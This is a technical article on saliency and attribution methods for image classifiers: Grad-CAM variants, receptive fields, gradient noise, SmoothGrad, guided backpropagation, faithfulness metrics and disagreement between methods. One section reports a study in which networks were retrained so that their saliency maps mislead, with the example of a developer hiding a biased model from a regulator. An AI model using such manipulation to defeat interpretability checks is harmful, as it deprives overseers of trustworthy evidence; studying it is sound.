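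HiResCAM's perfect score follows from the design, because the gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows. But those zeros also make it miss regions that can affect the output. Once enlarged, its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. HiResCAM can therefore never highlight the strip in between, which is more than a third of the image.

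### From the feature map back to the image

That strip is blank because a position in a feature map can depend on pixels outside the matching square of the image. The receptive field of a position is the area of the image that can affect its value. In the VGG experiment, the lowest connected row of the feature map is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image, but the pixels that can affect it reach down to row 170. A position in that layer can thus depend on pixels almost 100 rows away, while the enlarged map shows it as a square 16 pixels wide.

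In another example, from *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022), a network with a receptive field of 200 pixels and a step of 8 pixels between neighbouring positions produces a 4 by 4 grid from an image 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image spreads each value over a square 56 pixels wide, which is less than a tenth of the area the value depends on. Each position corresponds exactly to a 200-pixel patch only if the network has no padding, the extra border values that most networks add to stop their grids from shrinking.

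Some pixels in a receptive field matter more than others. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence by the gradient of a feature-map value with respect to that pixel. Many paths through the layers can connect a central pixel to that value, but very few connect a pixel at the edge. For example, on a single row of pixels, ten layers with equally weighted filters two pixels wide have a receptive field eleven pixels wide. The middle pixel has 252 paths, each end pixel has one, and the middle five pixels account for 89% of all paths.

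With more layers, the influence of pixels across the receptive field approaches a bell curve. Luo and colleagues proved that the width of this curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. In a deep network, most of the influence therefore comes from a small central part of the field. This is probably why enlarged Grad-CAM maps highlight relevant objects as often as they do.

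The enlarged map still doesn't necessarily show which pixels the network used. The proofs assume equal or random weights, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective area can grow during training. Their result is also an average over inputs, so on a particular image, an object far from the centre of the receptive field may determine the feature-map value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that nothing guarantees a simple match between feature-map positions and pixels, and that CAM patterns tend to take on the shape of the receptive field.

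Enlarging the map by ordinary interpolation doesn't account for any of this. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each value over the image as a bell curve as wide as the effective receptive field. The resulting map better shows where the evidence could have come from, but finding which pixels mattered within that area still requires changing the pixels themselves.

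Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields and finer grids, but their Grad-CAM maps tend to be less faithful. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) compared maps from three layers by keeping only the parts of the image that each map highlighted and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. The average fall was 44.53% for the deepest layer, 72.89% for the middle one, and 83.80% for the earliest.

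### Other ways to set the channel weights

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes gradient-based CAM methods as successive attempts to fix Grad-CAM's weaknesses while keeping its speed. Some later methods drop gradients and measure the effect of changing the input or the network. Most CAM methods, with or without gradients, still multiply each feature map by a single number. The table gives Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results for the part of the image that the network could not use.

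| Method | How it sets the channel weight | Spliced images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting positions with higher values more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Class score when only the regions where the channel is active remain visible | 19.9% | 18.5% |
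| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the class score when the whole feature map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |

None of the averages is close to zero, and they vary little compared with the spread between images, which was 8 to 13 percentage points for these methods.

Ablation-CAM takes its weights from real interventions on the network, but even these weights don't show where in the image a channel matters. In the worked example, setting the first feature map to zero changes the class score from 3 to −1, so its weight is 4/3. The second map's weight is −1/3. These weights correctly measure each channel's overall effect, but multiplying the first feature map by 4/3 still makes the bottom right as bright as the top left. After ReLU and rescaling, the result is identical to the Grad-CAM map.

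Score-CAM masks the image with an enlarged copy of each feature map, which assumes that positions in the map match pixels in the image. Receptive fields undermine that assumption. Score-CAM also converts the measured scores into positive weights, so no channel can count as evidence against a class. Both Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need a separate run of the network for every channel, and a deep layer often has hundreds.

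Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) address a different problem in *Grad-CAM++*. When a picture contains several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM often misses some of them. In their hypothetical example, three feature maps each respond to a different object, with 15, 4 and 2 active positions out of 80. If the gradient is 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, the channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller objects fade from the saliency map. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient intended to even out such differences.

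In practice, the coefficients seem to have very little effect. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) shows that each coefficient in the usual implementation equals 1/(2 + s), where s is the sum of the feature map times the gradient at that position. On a sample image, s mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so the coefficients were all close to one half. Rescaling removes a constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM without its negative gradients. When s is near −2, however, the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude. Across 10,000 images, the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000.

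Lerma and Lucas also found mistakes in the derivation of Grad-CAM++, which treats the coefficients as constants even though they depend on the feature maps. They compare this to solving ax = x² for a by differentiating both sides, which gives a = 2x instead of a = x. Grad-CAM++ often beats Grad-CAM in published comparisons, which they attribute mainly to its using only positive gradients. That change may help a map cover whole objects, but it discards evidence against the class and doesn't prevent the map from highlighting positions that the later layers ignore.

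Other variants address cases where the output is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even though the feature matters. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) replace the gradient at a single image with an average over many images. They mix the original in varying proportions with samples from a reference dataset and add some smoothing. The same team's *Not All CAMs Are Complete* (2026) gives this approach a theoretical basis in completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference input. The team claims to prove that completeness is necessary and sufficient for the weights to minimise infidelity, the gap between the output changes predicted from the scores and those that perturbing the input causes. Variants that only average gradients over noisy copies of the image violate completeness,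 so the team argues that they cannot be optimal.

*Soft Local Completeness Rethinking Completeness in XAI* (Haddad, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Some methods that violate it do well in tests, and any method can satisfy it by rescaling its scores afterwards. The two claims are compatible if Buono and colleagues' proof applies only to their own measure and family of methods. The worked example supports Haddad on sufficiency, because its Grad-CAM values add up to the class score even though one of the two bright corners is wrong. The 2024 version of Expected Grad-CAM may well correct for flat stretches, but it also averages over positions to get one weight per channel, so it can't separate those two corners either.

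### Networks trained to give misleading maps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that someone who controls training can also produce these errors deliberately. They took three trained image classifiers and trained them further, adding an objective that rewarded misleading saliency maps. Some of the altered networks gave maps that highlighted the border of every picture. Others swapped the maps for two objects, so that the map for an elephant highlighted a fire engine. Accuracy fell by only about 2% for the top answer and 1% for the top five.

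The effect held across the whole validation set, not just on hand-picked images, and networks altered to mislead one saliency method often misled others too. Grad-CAM was among the methods affected, although it passes the randomisation tests used to check whether a map depends on the trained network. Heo and colleagues give the example of a developer whose income predictor relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place but trains the network so that its maps no longer show it. A regulator who has only the altered network and its maps would find nothing wrong.

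Two of the three classifiers, a ResNet and a DenseNet, have pooling heads, so averaging the gradient can't be the cause of their misleading maps. There are at least two other possible causes. Wide receptive fields may let the network carry information about the object to positions at the border. Or the network may add the same amount to every class score at those positions, which brightens the border in every class's map but leaves the probabilities unchanged. HiResCAM would not reveal either cause, because it gives the same map as Grad-CAM at the last layer of these networks.

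## Pixel-level gradient maps and their noise

Pixel-level methods follow the gradient back to the input and give every pixel its own score. Their maps need no enlarging, unlike Grad-CAM maps, which don't show which pixels supplied the evidence even when enlarged. Pixel-level maps are speckled, however, with isolated bright dots on the background as well as on the object. Researchers have proposed several causes for the speckle and several ways to remove it, but some of the cleanest maps are only weakly related to the network's answer.

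### The plain gradient

The simplest pixel-level map is the gradient of the class score y with respect to the image x:

M(x) = ∂y/∂x

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used this gradient as a saliency map. They found that it located objects well enough to give a program a starting point for tracing them. One backward pass produces three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A common way to combine them is to keep the largest absolute value.

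Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, discuss how much the map's appearance depends on such drawing choices. For photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values, possibly because the gradient's sign depends on the surroundings: it is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their dataset. A few pixels also have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map can come out almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

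In Smilkov and colleagues' map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright dots only roughly match the animal, and many lie in places that look random. Running the method again gives exactly the same dots, so they are not measurement error. Each correctly gives the rate at which the score responds to a very small change in that pixel. People call the dots noise because it is hard to believe that a network recognises a gazelle by isolated pixels of grass. Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless list this as one possibility, and nobody can rule it out by looking at the map.

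### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also miss features that matter, as in the earlier example of an output that rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, deals with such flat stretches by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

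In the example, the slope is 1 over the first third of the path from the baseline of 0 to x = 3, and 0 over the rest. The average slope is one third, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 1, which equals the causal effect of replacing x with 0.

With several inputs, the scores satisfy completeness (they add up to the difference in output between image and baseline), but a single score need not equal the effect of replacing that input with its baseline value. For example, suppose y = ab, with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. The gradient with respect to each input rises from 0 to 1 along the straight line from baseline to input, averaging 0.5. Each input therefore gets a score of 0.5, even though setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

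Implementations approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses 50 steps, starting from an all-zero baseline image. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, the number of steps is too small.

Integrated gradients averages gradients over faded versions of the same image, which doesn't necessarily remove the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps less coherent than those from their own method on 200 randomly chosen images. They also warn that multiplying by the pixel values can put an edge from the photograph into the map even where the gradients have no edge.

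### Where the speckle comes from

One proposed cause is that the gradient changes abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained networks in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. Their smallest model maps one number to another through layers of 200 ReLU units. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the model had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which one value gives no information about the next.

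The gradients for two inputs become less correlated with depth because each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the gradient is a sum over all the paths that run through units that are on. In a deep network, two inputs share only a small fraction of these paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. The correlation between the two gradients is then 1/2ᴸ for a unit L layers from the output, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its result to its input. With the usual normalisation, the predicted correlation for a 100-layer ResNet is 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's result is divided by ten before it is added.

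These results hold for random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Smilkov and colleagues tested a trained network by moving in small steps between two photographs that look identical to the human eye. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at one pixel still varied widely, even relative to the largest gradient in the image. This shows that abrupt changes survive training, but the result covers only one pixel, so it doesn't establish how much of the speckle those changes cause.

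Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLU units. A ReLU passes any feature with a positive value, including background features, and the gradient flows back along the same route. In their examples, the background gradients were fairly small near the output but grew through repeated multiplication on the way back to the pixels.

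To test whether a map can highlight something irrelevant, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels. The patch covered about a tenth of the image and held no information about the class. Accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient maps were nonzero on the patch. They conclude that gradient maps can be misleading.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the version with reported measurements, every image had the same patch, so nothing in training would teach the network to ignore changes to it. Editing the patch might therefore change the class score, in which case the nonzero gradient is correct. The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class, but not that those pixels have no effect on the output.

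As further evidence, Kim and colleagues covered parts of the feature maps for 100 images. Covering the object reduced the correct class's lead more than covering the background did. The network still seemed to pass on background and object features about equally often, but they judged this by eye and left measuring it to later work.

Layers that shrink the grid also cause noise. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and zero to the others, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly. A filter that moves in steps of two pixels also distributes gradients unevenly. If it is three pixels wide, neighbouring placements overlap on every second pixel, so those pixels receive gradients from two placements and the ones in between from only one, which produces a fine checkerboard pattern.

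*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a gradient map consists of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. In a 50-layer ResNet, the amount jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than anything the network learned. When the researchers replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the amount clearly changed. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because they altered the suspected cause and measured the result. They suspect a different cause in vision transformers, where filtering out the high frequencies helped less.

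They regard the high frequencies as uninformative because a gradient without them predicted the effect of small image changes almost as well as the full gradient. Whether this holds depends on the change. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1, and smoothing replaces each with their average, 1. Brightening all four by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, as the smoothed gradient predicts. Brightening the first and third by 0.1 and darkening the others by 0.1 raises the score by 0.8, but the smoothed gradient predicts no change. Smoothing is therefore harmless for questions about whole regions, but it removes the pattern that an adversarial image could exploit.

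The three explanations are compatible, and no experiment has measured how much of the noise each one accounts for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or only the limits of the method.

### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed function

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts the methods for reducing noise into two groups, those that add noise and those that change the backward pass. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, belongs to the first group. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

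SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise width. One can average integrated gradients or guided backpropagation maps in the same way.

The function f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x), a straight line with a tiny ripple, shows what the averaging does. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(100x), which swings between −4 and 6. But raising x by 0.5 always raises f by between 0.487 and 0.513, so the ripple has little effect over that distance. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise in x with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine term by e^(−(100σ)²/2).

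| Noise width σ | Range of the averaged slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.01 | −2.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

At a width of 0.03, the result is 1 plus or minus 0.06 from any starting point. It is also the exact slope of a different function, the average of f over the same noise. Likewise, with enough samples, a SmoothGrad map of an image is the plain gradient map of a smoothed network, whose class score is the original network's average score over noisy copies of the image.

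The smoothed network is suitable for studying changes much larger than the ripple, such as a moderate change in the brightness of a whole region, but not very small changes. At x = 0.0314 the slope of f is −4, and raising x by 0.005 lowers f by about 0.019, while the smoothed slope of about 1 predicts a rise of 0.005. Someone investigating why an invisible perturbation changes a classifier's answer needs the slopes that SmoothGrad averages out.

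Smoothing also doesn't make a gradient measure the effect of removing part of the input. In the earlier example, where the output is flat above 1, the smoothed slope at x = 3 is still practically zero with a noise width of 0.1. Integrated gradients addresses flat regions like this one, whereas SmoothGrad addresses small, rapid fluctuations in the output.

Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Training with noise changes the network itself, so its plain gradient map describes the network people will use, whereas SmoothGrad alone produces a map of a smoothed version of the network they use.

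### Choosing the noise width and the number of samples

People usually state the noise width as a percentage of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that 10% to 20% gave the best balance between sharpness and keeping the structure of the image, although the best value varied between images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 5% to 20%.

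The ripple remains if the noise is too narrow, as at a width of 0.01 in the table, while noise that is too wide also removes real structure. For example, an output might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, fall back to 0 at x = 2, and be flat everywhere else. Its slope at x = 0.5 is 1, but averaging the slope with a noise width of 3 gives about 0.007, because the rising and falling parts nearly cancel.

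Wide noise can also produce images that the network no longer recognises. The map then explains an average score that reflects little of the network's original answer. Running the network on the noisy copies shows whether the class score and the predicted class stay roughly the same. If they don't, the noise is too wide for the map to explain that prediction.

Pixel values also have limits, and adding noise can push them out of range. For a completely black pixel, this happens with half of all noise samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add noise to the map and puts their share at up to 12.62%. Clipping them to the limit would keep the images valid but would make dark areas brighter and bright areas darker on average.

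Averaging too few samples adds a separate error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, n. In the sine example at a width of 0.03, individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging 50 of them leaves an error of about 0.5, far more than the remaining ripple of 0.06. Reducing the error to the size of the ripple would take around 3,500 samples.

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, and that number has become common. It may well be enough for viewing a map, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels, but it may not be enough for ranking individual pixels. To check, one can compute the map twice with different random noise and add samples until the two maps agree closely enough. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples. In Muzellec and colleagues' timings, 100 plain gradient maps took 0.78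 seconds and 100 SmoothGrad maps took 46.6 seconds.

### Guided backpropagation partly copies the image

Guided backpropagation, which supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, gets its sharp pictures by changing the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it to show which parts of an image activate a given unit. The methods differ in what they do at a ReLU unit with input z when a gradient R arrives from the layer above:

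| Method | Passes R back if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z is positive |
| Deconvolution (an earlier method) | R is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | z and R are both positive |

Springenberg and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation does not compute a true gradient. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the output is 2 times the first minus 3 times the second. At x = 1 the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided backpropagation drops the negative gradient at the second unit and returns 2, so it gets the direction of the effect wrong.

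Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces such good-looking pictures. They prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer, random weights and enough filters, the method approximately returns the input image, whichever class is chosen.

The argument starts with a single image patch. A filter's ReLU is on only if the sum of the products of the filter's and patch's values is positive, which means the filter resembles the patch at least slightly. The average of many such random filters points in the direction of the patch, because their other differences cancel out. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters with positive weights only, so the sum looks like the patch, and the patches together form the image. The plain gradient adds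 up the same filters with both positive and negative weights, which cancel in a random network and leave noise. Noise is the correct result for an untrained network, since it has learned nothing about any class.

Small filters make the copying easy, because a patch with few pixels needs few filters to reproduce it. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a random convolutional layer with 64 filters produced a better picture than a random fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

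The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, whose filters respond to particular patterns such as edges. There the method recovers only part of the image, mostly the patches that get through the convolutional layers. In a trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the guided backpropagation maps differed far less than the plain gradient maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda invisibly so that the network answered "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. (It also barely changes when one randomises the later layers.)

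Guided backpropagation can therefore show which image details reach the deeper layers, but not which of them the network used to choose a class.

### Whether denoising improves faithfulness

Most attempts to measure this restore pixels (insertion) or remove them (deletion) in the order a map ranks them. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Muzellec and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On a ResNet, plain gradients scored 0.18 and SmoothGrad 0.23. Filtering out the high frequencies raised these scores to 0.28 and 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Grad-CAM.

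The researchers chose how much to filter by maximising this same score on other images. A second measure, the correlation between a map's scores and the effect of removing random sets of pixels, barely changed with filtering, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for plain gradients. They attribute this to a bias in the measure, because random maps score better on it when they contain more high frequencies. The first measure could easily have the opposite bias. With a smooth map, the restored pixels form connected pieces of an object, which a network may recognise sooner than the same number of scattered pixels.

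Two other results from the same comparison are reasons for caution. Guided backpropagation scored 0.31 without filtering, well above SmoothGrad, although its maps hardly depend on the class. VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies, reached 0.36. SmoothGrad averages this variation away, but VarGrad's score suggests that it is larger in the regions the network relies on, even if the sign of any single fluctuation means little.

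*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* provides newer figures from 5,000 photographs and three networks. SmoothGrad used 25 samples. A lower deletion score is better.

| Network | Insertion, plain gradient | Insertion, SmoothGrad | Deletion, plain gradient | Deletion, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.564 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| Vision transformer | 0.257 | 0.406 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
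| CLIP image encoder | 0.173 | 0.360 | 0.093 | 0.067 |

SmoothGrad tripled the ResNet's insertion score but barely changed its deletion score. If it had simply found the important pixels more accurately, both should have improved. This fits the suspicion that insertion gives higher scores to maps that highlight connected regions. On the two transformers, guided backpropagation had the same insertion and deletion scores as the plain gradient, probably because those networks contain no ReLU units for it to modify.

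The advantage largely disappeared on medical images. With a ResNet-50 on ten datasets, SmoothGrad had a better insertion score on five and a worse one on the other five. It had a better deletion score on seven, mostly by small margins. On two datasets, the classifier put practically every image in the same class, so those results are weak evidence about explanations.

Kim and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest scores in each map, retrained a classifier, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy should fall if the highest-scoring pixels are the important ones. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.557 for plain gradients, 0.554 for SmoothGrad and 0.556 for a random ranking, so smoothing made almost no difference. But the researchers had first set the low scores in these maps to zero, which may have left much of the ranking arbitrary.

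In the evidence so far, smoothing often improves insertion scores on ordinary photographs but has no consistent benefit elsewhere. One could test whether even that improvement reflects faithfulness by adding random maps as smooth as the SmoothGrad maps to the comparison. If the random maps gained nearly as much over the plain gradient, the improvement would come from smoothness and not from a better choice of pixels.

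## What to do when two methods disagree

Saliency methods often give different maps for the same prediction, and the maps alone don't show which one to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement, meaning different top features, a different order of features, or opposite signs. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

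### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose method P gives four parts of an input, A to D, the scores 5, −4, 3 and 1, and method Q gives them −6, −2, 3 and 1. If we ignore the signs and rank the parts from largest score to smallest, the order is A, B, C, D for P and A, C, B, D for Q. The table compares the top three parts (k = 3) in the first four rows and all four in the last two.

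| Measure | Definition | P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k parts that the two methods have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
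| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs that have the same order in both rankings | 0.83 |

The same two maps can therefore score anything from 0 to 1. The measures also have different chance levels. For two random rankings of n features, the expected feature agreement is k/n, where k is the number of top features compared, and the expected rank agreement is 1/n. With five top features out of seven, feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, because any two such sets share at least three features.

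### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods but did not include Grad-CAM. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP instead change random combinations of features, fit a linear model to the resulting outputs and use its coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP weights the combinations so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output from adding that feature, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

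The data were records of criminal defendants (seven features), records of loan applicants (20 features), news sentences and photographs. For the news sentences, the model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The researchers compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but it is a strict measure. If two methods give the same 11 words in the same order, except that the last word in one list comes first in the other, rank agreement is 0 and feature agreement is 1. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, or about seven of 11 words in common, compared with about three expected by chance.

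On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored outlined regions for a ResNet-18, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. They may well be right, but the choice of methods could also explain the gap, because LIME and KernelSHAP follow almost the same procedure, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things. Summing the pixel scores within each region and repeating the comparison would have helped to separate the two explanations.

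On the defendant records, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, and the other two measure contribution.

### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry. For each pair of methods, according to the appendix, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

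When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. They gave three main kinds of reason, none of which involved checking what the network does. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data.

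Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five had no answer, and two would measure faithfulness. The first two groups make up the 86% of responses that the paper's introduction reports as describing arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements.

### Several correct answers for one function

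Methods can disagree even when each one is computed correctly. An example is f = ab at a = 1 and b = 2, where the output is 2.

| Method | a | b | Meaning of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | Rate at which the output changes with each input |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | Fall in the output when that input alone becomes 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | Each input's share of the fall when both become 0 |
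| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | Each input's share of the fall when b becomes 0 and a stays at 1 |

The gradient ranks a first, and integrated gradients from (1, 0) ranks b first, so their rank correlation is −1. Both rankings are correct answers to different questions. The last two rows come from the same method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 study of flood detection in radar images, counts differences between settings of one method as disagreement too.

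The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses a straight line, which gives a and b 1 each. If the path from (0, 0) instead raises a to 1 and then b to 2, the output stays at 0 during the first stage, so b gets the whole 2. In the reverse order, a gets the whole 2. The straight-line result equals the average over the two orders, which is the Shapley value.

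### Target, replacement value and path

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) groups attribution methods by what they measure and which baseline they use. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient times input measures contributions relative to a fixed baseline of zero, and integrated gradients measures them relative to a baseline the user chooses. Shapley-based methods average over many baselines drawn from the data.

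Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even in a simple sum. Suppose a model adds x₁ and x₂, which average 0 and 2 in the data. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.5, the contributions are 1 and 2.5 when measured against a baseline of zero, but 1 and 0.5 when measured against the averages.

Koenen and Wright trained networks on synthetic tables in which they knew each feature's true effect. They correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. After they rescaled the features to average zero, most methods other than the plain-gradient ones gave similar results, although gradient times input did worse on nonlinear effects. They conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement.

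That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Their data had no interactions between features and no correlated features, the two causes of disagreement that Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) identify in *GRANITE*. In one *GRANITE* example, the output contains the term 3x₁x₂, and x₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. The effect of x₁ is zero when averaged over x₂, but 3x₁x₂ when x₂ is held at its actual value. Both groups can be right about the data they studied.

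Koenen and Wright also found that the plain gradient measured contributions poorly but was very good at identifying which features a network used at all. When the effects were linear, it separated 10 relevant features from 10 irrelevant ones almost perfectly. The same method can therefore suit one question about a network but not another.

Sarpong and Commey describe five choices behind any set of scores: how to represent a missing feature, the baseline, the path, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This is a good rule for reading heatmaps, but slightly too strict. Gradient times input and integrated gradients give identical scores for a linear function with a baseline of zero. In the product example, gradient times input gives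 (2, 2) and integrated gradients gives (1, 1), which shows that the function is not linear between the baseline and the input.

### "Why this class" and "why this and not that"

Two maps can also differ because they explain different comparisons between classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) distinguishes pointwise questions ("why a husky?") from contrastive ones ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"), and questions about a single class from questions about a group, such as all dogs. The paper shows three Grad-CAM maps for the same photograph of a sports car and the same ResNet-50, one each for "why a sports car?", "why not a convertible?" and "why not any other car?".

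A map explaining one class score and a map explaining the difference between two class scores need not have overlapping top regions. Suppose the "sports car" score is 3 × wheels + roof, the "convertible" score is 3 × wheels − roof, and both features equal 1. The wheels contribute 3 to the "sports car" score and the roof contributes 1. If we subtract the "convertible" score to explain why the model chose "sports car" over "convertible", the wheels contribute 0 to the difference and the roof contributes 2.

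Elisha and colleagues designed four tests for contrastive and group questions. The tests black out the highlighted pixels and track the probabilities of the classes involved. IIA, a method that three of the four researchers had helped to develop, came first in all four tests, but only third among the methods for convolutional networks on an older contrastive measure. The researchers take the lower ranking as a sign that the older measure is faulty, but that reasoning assumes that IIA gives the better maps, which the tests were supposed to determine.

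### A procedure for comparing two maps

Much apparent disagreement disappears once both maps refer to the same quantity. One can proceed as follows:

1. **Match the output.** Decide on the question, then compute both maps for the same number, whether that is a class score, a probability or the difference between two class scores.
2. **Match the units.** Score the same parts, for instance by adding up signed pixel contributions within each region. Compare contributions with contributions, by multiplying a plain gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. Don't rescale the maps separately.
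3. **Match the replacement value.** Check what zero stands for. If the software subtracts the average colour from each image before running the network, zero is that average and not black.
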